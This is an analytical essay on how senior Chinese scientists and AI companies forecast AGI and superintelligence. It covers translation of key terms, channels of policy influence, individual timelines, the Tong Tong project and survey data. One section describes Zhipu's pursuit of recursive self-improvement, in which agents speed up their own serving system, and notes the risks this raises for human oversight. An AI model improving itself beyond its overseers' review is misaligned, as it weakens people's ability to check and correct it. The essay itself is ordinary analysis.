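# Chinese scientists' views on when AGI will arrive, and what they mean for AI safety cooperation

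## Who speaks for Chinese science on AGI, and who listens?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. A timeline is an estimate of when either will arrive. American researchers and company heads argue about timelines constantly, mostly in public. People in China discuss them less, and officials there are even warier of the subject, so outsiders tend to read too much into what does appear. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter post by a regular participant in expert dialogues between China, the United States and Europe, describes foreigners filling the gap with guesses, sometimes that China has a hidden "Manhattan Project".

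Chinese scientists and companies also mean different things by AGI. According to Geopolitechs, many companies that talk about AGI have no agreed definition even internally. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent. Tong Tong is a simulated child that started out in one room with a few toys and now does household chores. Few people who forecast AGI would count Tong Tong, so scientists who give different dates may be predicting different events.

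### Two words that do not translate cleanly

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". Heide points out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render it as "AGI", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The choice matters because a general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, as any current chatbot does, while AGI has to match human abilities.

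In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. The South China Morning Post reported this as the first appearance of AGI in a Politburo statement. But the state-run Economic Daily, which Heide quotes, explained the phrase as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that doesn't mention human-level ability.

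The five-year plan of March 2026 caused the same confusion with a clause on exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* was the title of a post about it on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was a better translation. The poster agreed that this changed things, since "AGI" would mean Beijing wants to find a route to a machine that equals a human, while "general-purpose" AI would mean it wants more versatile software. The poster later made the fair point that a five-year plan steers officials' careers and state money in a way the 2017 document did not, and the commenter granted that the phrase is ambiguous.

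William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The term's history supports them, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the concept that Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. But the brackets settle the meaning only where a writer includes them, and the clause in the five-year plan has none. A scientist talking about when 通用人工智能 will arrive probably means AGI, but translating the phrase that way in a planning document requires more evidence.

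The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese AI standard, has "security" in the English title its drafters chose, but CSET's translators used "safety" in most of the text.

A Chinese lab that endorses "AI safety" may mean keeping AI under human control, stopping a chatbot from discussing Taiwan, or both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025 in the name of *anquan* ("safety" or "security"). The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge three months earlier contributed to the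 standards.

### The scientific establishment

The scientists who matter most for policy have some kind of state standing. The highest title is academician, a lifetime honour awarded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Academy of Sciences also runs research institutes, while the Academy of Engineering mainly awards honours and gives advice. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the AI field in China, is an academician of the Academy of Sciences, and Gao Wen of Peking University is an academician of the Academy of Engineering. Others have standing through a post. Zeng Yi directs a centre on AI ethics and governance at the Academy of Sciences and has briefed the UN Security Council, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

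Two Beijing institutes have similar names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), chaired by Peking University professor Huang Tiejun, is a state-backed nonprofit founded in 2018. It was among the first organisations in China to build large language models. Zhu Songchun heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, is BAAI's counterpart in Shanghai. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rates the laboratory as one of the most active Chinese organisations in safety research.

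The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. Its engineers test AI systems and its policy analysts help regulators write rules.

Among the universities, Tsinghua has the most influence in AI governance. Xue Lan and Liang Zheng work on policy there, as does the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whom Xi Jinping has praised in a personal letter. Peking University's strength is technical. Renmin University, traditionally a school for the social sciences and for Party cadres, now has its own AI school.

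These circles overlap heavily. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how some of the same people set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The association's Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists its address and phone number as Tsinghua's and includes BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory among its members.

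### How a scientist's view travels upward

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the making of Chinese AI rules as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine what kind of problem it is. Third, scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue over solutions. Fourth, the bureaucracies fight over the text. Ideas also move back and forth between the layers. Scientists contribute mostly in the third layer, and up to 2023 they had real room to influence policy there because Xi set the direction on AI without managing the details.

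The Politburo study session is the most visible way for Chinese scientists to reach the country's top leaders. The general secretary chooses a topic, and party officials pick an expert and work on the lecture with them. One lecturer described more than three months of preparation, and there can be three dress rehearsals. After the lecture, the members discuss it and Xi gives a speech. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary of Xi's remarks but not of the lecture. According to the translator's notes to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), these sessions happen about every six weeks. Only two have dealt with AI, one in October 2018 with Gao Wen and one in April 2025 with Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University.

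An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who set out the procedure above, thinks the sessions mostly broadcast the leader's settled view rather than change the leaders' minds, and that the organisers choose a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects. If so, the choice of lecturer is a weak clue to Xi's thinking, and Zheng's background is consistent with two different readings. The contributor was encouraged that both lecturers had spoken about AI's dangers; Gao had co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. Helen Toner of CSET, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, noted that Zheng is an old-school specialist in computer vision, and concluded that language models and AGI were of no special interest to the Politburo.

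Scientists' wording can also reach China's leaders, but it may lose much of its original meaning. Xue Lan was lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and a group of scientists that included Xue used the phrase again in a 2024 statement from Venice. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Xi borrowed directly from the scientists. ChinaTalk considers the influence plausible but notes that Xi was talking about spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries, while the scientists meant protection from its dangers.

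Scientists also advise the government through committees, but what they say there rarely becomes public. Zheng sat on the first Expert Advisory Committee for State Informatization and served as a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state technology programme. The science ministry has set up its own committees on AI ethics.

The drafting of regulations is easier to trace. In China's first wave of AI regulation, the Cyberspace Administration chose the issues, got approval from the Party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts with outside experts, and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories. Outsiders could influence the result. The Carnegie Endowment credits the company Tencent with replacing the word "deepfakes", which had a bad reputation, with "deep synthesis", the term used in the regulation.

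Some technical standards documents list their drafters. One on generative AI, translated by CSET, credits dozens, including the legal scholars Zhang Linghan and Hong Yanqing. A similar coalition produced the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, and the acknowledgments include universities, research labs, Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) shows that such texts turn into standards quickly. Ten days after the framework's release, the standards committee was already recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard on grading AI risks. A scientist with a specific worry would probably have more influence in a drafting group than by giving a speech.

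Experts also publish in the Party's journals, above all *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical magazine. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontiers and competitive landscape of AI") there in May 2026 (Yu 2026). As is standard for such articles, it opens with Xi's instructions and the latest Party plenum. Yu then reports that, according to CAICT's own monitoring, the release cycle of top models is shrinking from months to weeks, and claims that AI is moving towards "self-evolution". An article like this mainly explains policy to officials, but it also lets an expert give them a technical judgement.

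### Whose words carry weight

China specialists have long judged a statement's authority by where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy, a rule that Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, passed on to Michael Swaine. Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* sorts sources into authoritative ones that speak for the regime, quasi-authoritative ones that indirectly convey an important organisation's view, and non-authoritative ones, which include nearly everything scholars publish under their own names.

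In the middle category, Party bodies often publish under an invented personal name that sounds like their own title. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains that "Zhong Zuwen" is a pun on "article of the Central Organization Department", the office that handles Party appointments. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, conclude that the pen names they investigated do represent the organ behind them, though with less authority than the top commentaries in the *People's Daily*. But The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) notes that Swaine had demoted "Zhong Sheng", a pen name used for commentary on foreign affairs, to a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The same guide warns against the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid that foreign reporters often quote as China's voice.

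Swaine was sorting reactions to American foreign policy. Carried over to AI, the rule gives roughly this order, from most to least authoritative:

| Statement | Whose position it carries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi's, and so the Party line | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 |
| Central plan | The Party and government, after bargaining | Five-year plan, March 2026 |
| Article under a collective pen name | The Party body behind the name | "Zhong Zuwen" |
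| Signed article in a Party journal | The writer's, within limits the editors accept | Yu Xiaohui in *Qiushi*, May 2026 |
| Interview | The speaker's | Zhu Songchun on the state broadcaster CGTN |
| Conference remark | The speaker's, sometimes off the cuff | Zhang Bo at the 2022 Wuzhen internet conference |

Framework 2.0 is hard to place in this order because it is official but sits well below a central plan. The order ranks statements only by how much they reveal about Beijing's position. An interview or an unguarded remark is usually better evidence of what a scientist believes than a polished article in *Qiushi*.

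High-ranking texts are worth reading very closely. Miller's *Valedictory* gives the example of the "four modernizations". Chinese media always listed agriculture first until February 1981, when they moved industry to first place and kept it there. Nobody explained the change, but the order was so consistent before and after that it looked deliberate. A close reader can also infer more than a text says. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) treats Xi's 2018 remarks on AI as presupposing an ambition to build AGI, though it concedes that he did not use the term. This inference about Xi's intentions should not carry the authority of his speech.

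### What stays out of public view

Self-censorship makes it hard to take public statements at face value. Experts who know the system generally will not voice a belief that conflicts with the Party line, and some repeat messages they have instructions to promote. Logogram adds that they have considerable leeway on questions the leadership has not yet decided, and in 2023 the Carnegie Endowment found the debate on AI governance unusually open by Chinese standards. So a forecast about AGI is probably some evidence of what the forecaster believes. Silence is much harder to interpret, because a scientist who never mentions AGI may think it far off, find the subject risky, or just have other interests.

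Logogram gives good reason to doubt the common suspicion abroad that Chinese scientists talk about AI's dangers to reassure foreigners, at least for the three scientists it covers. Most of their remarks are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at Chinese events, with no promotion in English. More ordinary motives still deserve some attention. Zhang Bo, for example, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

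The biggest gap is private advice. Miller describes two systems of political communication in China, one public and one "internal" (内部), which has restricted circulation. The internal system informs decisions, and its contributors can disagree openly and offer competing options because outsiders cannot easily see it. The public system mostly explains decisions the leadership has already made. In 2018, Miller thought the internal system was still working, even though much of its old content had become public. A scientist who tells a conference that AGI is decades away may have written something quite different in an internal report, and we cannot check this from published statements.

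## When do senior Chinese scientists expect AGI?

Few senior Chinese scientists publicly give a date for AGI, and the dates they give range from about 2029 to the end of the century. Even one person's forecasts can seem to conflict. Huang Tiejun said in 2024 that a machine able to do anything people can do was 20 years away. In 2026 he said that AGI already exists "to a certain extent", probably without abandoning his earlier forecast.

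### Dates, and people who won't give one

Huang, who chairs BAAI, has the longest record as a forecaster. According to Logogram, he predicted in a 2015 article that 2025 would show whether machines can surpass humans. The article was about a "superbrain", a machine that matches or outdoes the human brain. He expected AGI itself around 2045, not 2025, and still did in 2024, when he forecast that in 20 years AI would perceive the world like humans, do anything humans can, and run orders of magnitude faster. That description sounds closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

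Huang's 2026 claim is about a more modest kind of AGI. He made it in an interview with the Chinese outlet The Intellectual, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He says the 1990s concept of AGI assumed that a machine would need self-awareness, which AI has not achieved, or at least the question remains open. But if AGI means a system that performs a wide variety of tasks as people do, he thinks we have it. He also thinks today's models are more capable than many humans.

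Logogram leaves open whether 2025 settled the matter. By Huang's own account it did, though partly for reasons he didn't stress in 2015. He argued then that there was no fundamental obstacle to approximating the brain, either physically or in simulation, and listed the accumulation of data as one of several drivers. Data turned out to be the main driver, and copying a brain proved unnecessary.

Zhang Yaqin, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, gives the most detailed timeline. In September 2025 he discussed AGI with Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund. Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) summarises Zhang's forecast as about four years for "informational intelligence", ten for "physical intelligence" and 15 to 20 for "biological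 intelligence". Roughly, these are AI that deals with information, with objects and with living things. The forecast puts AGI at about 2029, similar to timelines heard in San Francisco, if AGI means intellectual work alone, or 2035 if it must also handle physical tasks such as cooking.

Zhang's later remarks give no sign that he has changed his timeline. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports his view that robots could outnumber people by around 2035, and that within about ten years people may work two days a week without a pay cut. In June 2026, he said that physical AI was about five years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT, according to *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026). A breakthrough around 2031 is compatible with maturity around 2035.

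The longest estimate comes from a team at Tsinghua and Renmin University, who calculated in early 2025 that AGI was 70 years away (blog post, *10²⁶ parameters, AGI will take another 70 years!*, 2025). The team concluded that AGI needs 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and that the chips would cost 40 million times Apple's market value. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model of 2025, has about a trillion (10¹²) parameters, so the team's model would be 100 trillion times larger.

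This forecast assumes that models can become more capable only by growing larger. In September 2025, Zhang Yaqin told a Tsinghua audience that gains from scaling up initial training were slowing and that work was moving to later training stages, to running models more efficiently, and to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Progress since then has followed that path. The 70-year figure is of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive if models can improve without growing by 14 orders of magnitude.

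Zhang Bo describes levels of machines rather than dates. In January 2026 he gave the closing speech at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua held with the AI company Zhipu. In the speech, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he sorts future machines by the kind of "subject" they could be. He says machines that act on their own are already here and welcome, but machines that can bear responsibility have yet to arrive, and he thinks the technical problems are severe. He says people fear conscious machines most, but he told the people from companies in the audience that they may not need to think that far ahead.

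Even so, Zhang, who helped set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978, has changed his mind about what the technology can do. In 2022 he called machine intelligence "rudimentary". Before large language models appeared, he strongly opposed his students starting businesses, but now he thinks the best of them should.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016. His laboratory's roadmap for safe AGI orders its stages from perception and reasoning through decision-making to autonomy and collaboration, but doesn't date them. Dated forecasts from Andrew Yao, Gao Wen and Zeng Yi are hard to find, though Gao has written about AGI's risks.

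| Who, and when | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun, 2024 | Machines that can do anything people do, much faster | About 2045 |
| Huang Tiejun, 2026 | Systems that do a wide variety of tasks as people do | Partly here |
| Zhang Yaqin, September 2025 | Informational intelligence | About 2029 |
| Zhang Yaqin, September 2025 | Physical intelligence | About 2035 |
| Zhang Yaqin, September 2025 | Biological intelligence | 2040 to 2045 |
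| Tsinghua and Renmin team, early 2025 | AGI | About 2095 |
| Zhang Bo, January 2026 | Responsible, then conscious, machines | No date |
| Zhu Songchun, 2025 | An agent that grows up like a child | Here already, as Tong Tong |

Only the 70-year estimate and Huang's older one count as timeline scepticism, the view that AGI is decades away or out of reach of present methods. Zhu is a different kind of sceptic, who doubts that the companies now promising AGI are on a path to it.

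### Tong Tong, the simulated child

Zhu's institute, BIGAI, opened in 2020 with state backing and openly aims to build AGI. CSET notes in its study of BIGAI that the institute has chosen not to pursue giant language models. In a speech at a Peking University forum, translated in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu argued that China should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and "small data", which means learning from a few examples, as a child does, instead of from most of the internet.

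Tong Tong is an example of how this is supposed to work. Zhu described her upbringing to CGTN, in remarks that Geopolitechs published. At first her world was a tabletop with toys that she had to pick up, move and pile into shapes. The researchers then let her move around the room, where she learned to walk, dance and turn somersaults. After that they gave her an apartment with bedrooms, a toilet and a washing machine, and parents, grandparents and later a younger brother, Tian Tian, to deal with. Next came a kindergarten. She now lives in a simulated town, where one of her tasks is to find out who is responsible for a cat by going back and forth among different kinds of people.

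In each larger world, a system can learn something it couldn't learn in the previous one. On a tabletop, it can learn that objects fall over, but not that other people have different wishes, because no one else is there. Language models are built in nearly the opposite order. They start with adults' writing, and engineers later add pictures, tools and sometimes a robot body. Zhu is betting that a system must learn about physics and family life first for its later knowledge to have any foundation.

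In March 2025 BIGAI presented version 2.0 of Tong Tong, and the Global Times (2025) reported that she had the cognitive abilities of a five- or six-year-old, up from two or three at her debut a year earlier. Zhu gives no year for an adult Tong Tong. She would turn 18 in 2029 if she kept gaining three years of age for each year of work, but that date is unreliable because there is no reason to think the scale is linear.

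The bigger problem is that the scale measures mental age, which a language model doesn't have, since it can outdo most professional programmers and still misjudge a scene that any toddler would understand. Tong Tong may well be developing in a more balanced way, but it has shown its abilities in worlds its makers designed, and they enlarge those worlds step by step as part of its training. To be a serious rival, it would have to do something useful outside them that a language-model agent can't do.

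Zhu also told CGTN that most people in companies who talk about AGI have not done deep research on it and use the term to raise money and attract attention. There is some truth in this, but Zhu competes for money and attention too. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* records his proposal to a national advisory body that China treat AGI as a modern version of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the country's crash programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, a feature presenting Zhu as the challenger to language models, includes a note that his own institutes supported it.

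### The technical case for doubt, tested in 2026

Many other Chinese scientists share Zhu's doubts and question whether large language models lead to general intelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines their views. They mainly argue that the models lack understanding, a grasp of cause and effect, contact with the physical world, the ability to keep learning, goals of their own, and a body or brain-like design. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

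People often confuse two complaints when they say a model lacks "understanding". One is that the model shuffles words without grasping them. Huang answers this by pointing to a change in the software. Before 2018, programs represented each word as a point in a mathematical space, with words that often appeared together placed close together. The point was the same in every sentence, so it captured a word's average meaning but not its meaning in context. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead computes how every word in a passage relates to every other. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an enormous eighteenth-century novel whose clues run across dozens of chapters. To predict the next word well in such a book, a model has to keep track of who did what to whom, and he thinks models often do this better than most human readers.

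The other complaint is that scientists don't understand the model, and so can't call it intelligent. Huang calls this a "typical bookish mindset". The Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics, and in his view engineering usually comes first and the science follows. He admits that he used to think the opposite. His reply works as an argument about capability, because flying proves that an aircraft can fly. It would be a much weaker argument that the aircraft is safe for passengers, but Huang's interviewer was asking about intelligence.

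Zhang Bo has a stronger version of this doubt. He divides AI into three generations. The first followed hand-written rules and was rigid. The second learns from data, and is hard to explain, easy to fool and difficult to control. He expects the third to fix these faults by combining knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. AI companies arguably already do something like this when they train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as writing code that has to pass tests. The model learns to propose answers and a rule-based program checks them, which makes the results more reliable but doesn't make the model easier to explain. Zhang's objection therefore still applies to transparency and control, but it is no longer a reason to think that AGI is far away.

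In September 2026, Zhipu, the Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, used its GLM-5.3 models to speed up the system that serves them to users, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Within two weeks, the system was handling about three times as much work. The news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) describes the work in *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), "Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest RSI [recursive self-improvement] loop".

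The agent found that moving stored data between machines was taking more than 30 per cent of the time, when it should have happened in the background. It followed the chain of calls from one programming language into another and discovered that a piece of code never released a lock, so everything else had to wait. Fixing the lock cut that share of the time to below 1 per cent. In another case, the agent read existing code from other projects, worked out a general pattern for optimising it, and used that to make a slow component 1.71 times faster. Anyone who watched a human engineer do this would say the engineer had worked out why the system was slow.

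But the agents had help. According to Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, they usually got stuck because they didn't know why performance had got worse, and rarely because they couldn't write the code. If throughput dropped 20 per cent, that figure alone didn't show which layer was at fault or what to measure next, and a full test took hours. So Tang's team built tools that gave quick, local and checkable answers about whether a calculation was right, where the time went, and which option worked best under which conditions. Language models can now reason well about causes when someone has made the causes visible, but in September 2026 people were still doing much of that work.

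The doubters have a better case when it comes to the physical world. BAAI's answer is Emu3, which its researchers described in *Nature* in February 2026. Emu3 splits images and video into discrete units, as language models do with text, and learns by predicting the next unit. Most video generators instead start from visual noise and clean it up step by step. This produces attractive pictures, but Huang thinks it teaches the system little about how the things in them relate. Because robot movements can also be split into units, BAAI turned Emu3 into a robot controller without redesigning it. It did as well as models made specially for robots on CALVIN, a test of long chains of manipulation tasks. Its successor, Emu3.5, began to predict how objects move and affect each other as the researchers made it larger.

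This counts against Zhu's view, because it suggests that the method he rejects can learn some of what he built Tong Tong's apartment to teach. Both men work at Peking University and run state-backed institutes, so this is not a disagreement between professors and entrepreneurs. Huang concedes that a large gap remains. He says that knowing the world takes more than not bumping into tables, and that the training data contain almost nothing about whether a wall is concrete or glass, or how concrete hardens. He attributes the gap to a shortage of data, which more experiments and measurements would fix, but they would not fix the problem Zhu sees, which is the method itself.

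In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a visit to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin found that China's advantage in robot hardware is real, but that robots are held back by software, training and the control of hands and arms. Unitree, a leading maker, produced perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still did about 80 per cent of its assembly by hand. A speaker at AGI-Next made a related point about science, saying that even impressive systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have not transformed drug development, because someone still has to run the experiments. So "AI can't yet handle the physical world" is a fair description of 2026, but it is also compatible with AGI by the end of the decade, if AGI means intellectual tasks.

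The developers themselves consider memory a weakness. At AGI-Next, Tang said that models remember and keep learning far less well than people do, and listed these among the abilities they still lack, along with integrating sight, sound and touch. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, added that Chinese researchers avoid problems like long-term memory because nobody knows whether they can be solved, whereas other labs have already shown that pretraining works. Individual models still have this weakness, but Zhipu has found a way around part of it. The business outlet Yicai reports that each task an agent completes can become training material for its successor, so later models can learn from tasks that the agent itself may forget.

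The critics' case looks strongest on goals. Tang says that people at Zhipu still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. Everyone agrees that whether AI can be self-aware is an open question, though Tang is inclined to think it can. Zhang Yaqin adds that nobody has clear algorithms for intuition, emotion or consciousness. These points, even if true, have little to do with when AI will be able to do most intellectual work, because an employee can do a job even when the boss sets every goal.

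The remaining arguments concern the body and the brain. In 2015 Huang expected to reach AGI by approximating the brain, and in a 2021 paper he and his co-authors suggested that only copying a whole brain could give a machine human values. He now calls next-token prediction the only general path. Zhu has not changed his mind. His doctoral supervisor, the mathematician David Mumford, sides with him and favours AI with the brain's top-down architecture. A brain-like design may still prove cheaper or safer, or need far less data, but the evidence of 2026 rules out the claim that general abilities require one.

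### Chinese companies and the self-improvement loop

Company heads have changed their expectations more than the professors have. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, once said AGI would not arrive before 2034, while Elon Musk was predicting 2026. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a June news story, describes this as typical of a period when Chinese firms, short of chips, concentrated on applications. It presents Tencent's hiring of Yao as a sign that the period is ending.

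DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng's company, never fitted the pattern. In the NBC News article *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of CSET said that China is not interested only in applications. She said some Chinese researchers and parts of the government have long wanted AGI and superintelligence, though this interest was mainly at smaller start-ups like DeepSeek. Graylin says the company is now adding images and sound to its models because it considers them necessary for AGI.

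DeepSeek skipped AGI-Next, apparently because it was busy with a new model, but one of its engineers, Liu Shengyu, has been franker than most executives. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run fast. In September 2026 he blogged that AI would probably write them as well as he does within six months to a year. Irene Zhang (2026) translates the post, which went viral, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu continues his work because rival companies would make him obsolete anyway. His forecast covers only one narrow skill, but he has spent years on that skill, and the forecast is easier to check than most professors' predictions about AGI.

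Alibaba, under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, brought the word "superintelligence" into mainstream Chinese business when it presented a "roadmap to artificial superintelligence" in the autumn of 2025. Afra Wang, who studies Chinese technology, told NBC News that this was new, "especially among the biggest tech companies in China". Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, sounded more down to earth. He told AGI-Next that what people call AGI is really about the long tail, the rare problems for which users have searched everywhere and found no help. He put the chance that a Chinese company will lead the world in AI in three to five years at 20 per cent, and called that very optimistic. He said American firms have perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that Alibaba uses most of its own just to serve customers.

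Lin's remark matters for interpreting other Chinese timelines. Someone with a fraction of OpenAI's chips may well think AGI is far off for China but close for the world, and readers can rarely tell from a short quotation which timeline the speaker means.

Zhipu's position changed fastest. In September 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on, and that AI might surpass people in only some respects by 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). A year later, the company raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 per cent of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that makes the next one more capable.

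Zhipu's plan has three parts. First, models would produce their own training data by playing against each other, running code and checking each other's answers, with people doing spot checks. Second, agents would collect real tasks, attempt them and write programs to verify the results, so that later models could practice on the same tasks. Third, models would improve the software they run on, as GLM-5.3 did in September. Tang wrote of the September result that "the smallest loop already exists" but that full self-improvement is still far away.

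He is right to be careful about how much this shows. Making a system run three times as fast doesn't make it smarter, but it saves computing power, which a company using Chinese chips badly needs and could use for training. The improvement becomes recursive only if the better system leads to a better model that then improves the system again, and the September work completed that cycle once at most. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that brings new risks for human oversight.

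Vincent Chow (2026) reported in June, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that other Chinese developers were also pursuing self-improving AI, as Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to it. In September, 35 Chinese researchers published an outline of five levels of such systems, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Yao, at Tencent, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In June, Wallstreetcn (2026), in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* ("Yao Shunyu's first appearance at a Tencent conference"), quoted him comparing the state of AI to the personal computer in the 1970s. He wants to build a long-term organisation in China around AGI, and describes AI as a long game whose second half has only just begun.

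### AGI without superintelligence?

Jacques Thibodeau, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are now, or have been for some time, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (*Trump on superintelligence*, 21 November 2026). Being "AGI-pilled" means taking AGI seriously enough to plan around it. In his view, the companies expect AI that can do human work but don't really consider AI that far exceeds the best humans in everything. Western commentators had insisted for years that China was not AGI-pilled, according to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026).

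He presents this as an impression, and it describes well how the companies talk. Graylin heard much the same in Shanghai, where labs defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Even when Chinese executives say "superintelligence", they often mean less by it than an American would. Tang said at AGI-Next that a computer's storage, programming and search might add up to superintelligence, and explained this as perhaps exceeding people in certain areas, which chess programs already do. Zhang Peng's idea of partial superintelligence in 2030 is about as modest.

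Alibaba is the obvious exception, though a roadmap costs less than a training run, and Zhu would call it fundraising. Zhipu is a more serious exception because it is spending billions on getting AI to take over AI research and speed it up, which is the usual reason for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI. Zhipu presents the plan as a way to get more data, more practice tasks and faster software, all of which a company would want even if progress stopped at the human level. But the process could lead to superintelligence even if the engineers building it don't expect it to.

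The impression does not extend to the scientific establishment either. Huang wrote in 2015 about a machine that outgrows humanity, and he hoped that people would merge with it. Some of the professors took superintelligence seriously long before the companies would discuss it, and they put it decades away. The companies talk about AI that does ordinary human-level work, and they are already spending money on what could take AI beyond that level. Thibodeau himself expects that the range of acceptable opinion could shift quickly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and if it succeeds, it will struggle to keep saying that superintelligence is too vague to put a date on.

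## What do surveys of Chinese researchers and students show?

The handful of scientists who discuss AGI in public may not be typical of Chinese researchers, and few surveys exist to check this. In the best-known one, from 2016, AI researchers who had studied in China expected human-level AI almost half a century earlier than those who had studied in the United States, which contradicts the usual picture of Chinese researchers as skeptical about AGI. Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI experts in China from 2025 or 2026, so the available surveys don't show current views.

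### Earlier dates from Asia

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, run in May and June 2016, of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include surgery and folding laundry, so high-level machine intelligence is harder to reach than AGI.

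Each person gave three estimates, such as the chance of these machines existing within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent at 45 years for the whole sample, 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for North Americans. The two countries with the most respondents were even further apart, with China at 28 years (2044) and the United States at 76 (2092). Seniority and citations didn't predict people's answers. In a regression controlling for both, respondents with North American degrees predicted a wait nearly three times as long as those with Asian degrees.

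Respondents "from Asia" are those who took their first degree there. Many had since moved abroad, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California would count as Chinese. The group probably included only about 80 people for the whole continent, since 259 people answered this question and about 30 per cent of all respondents had Asian degrees.

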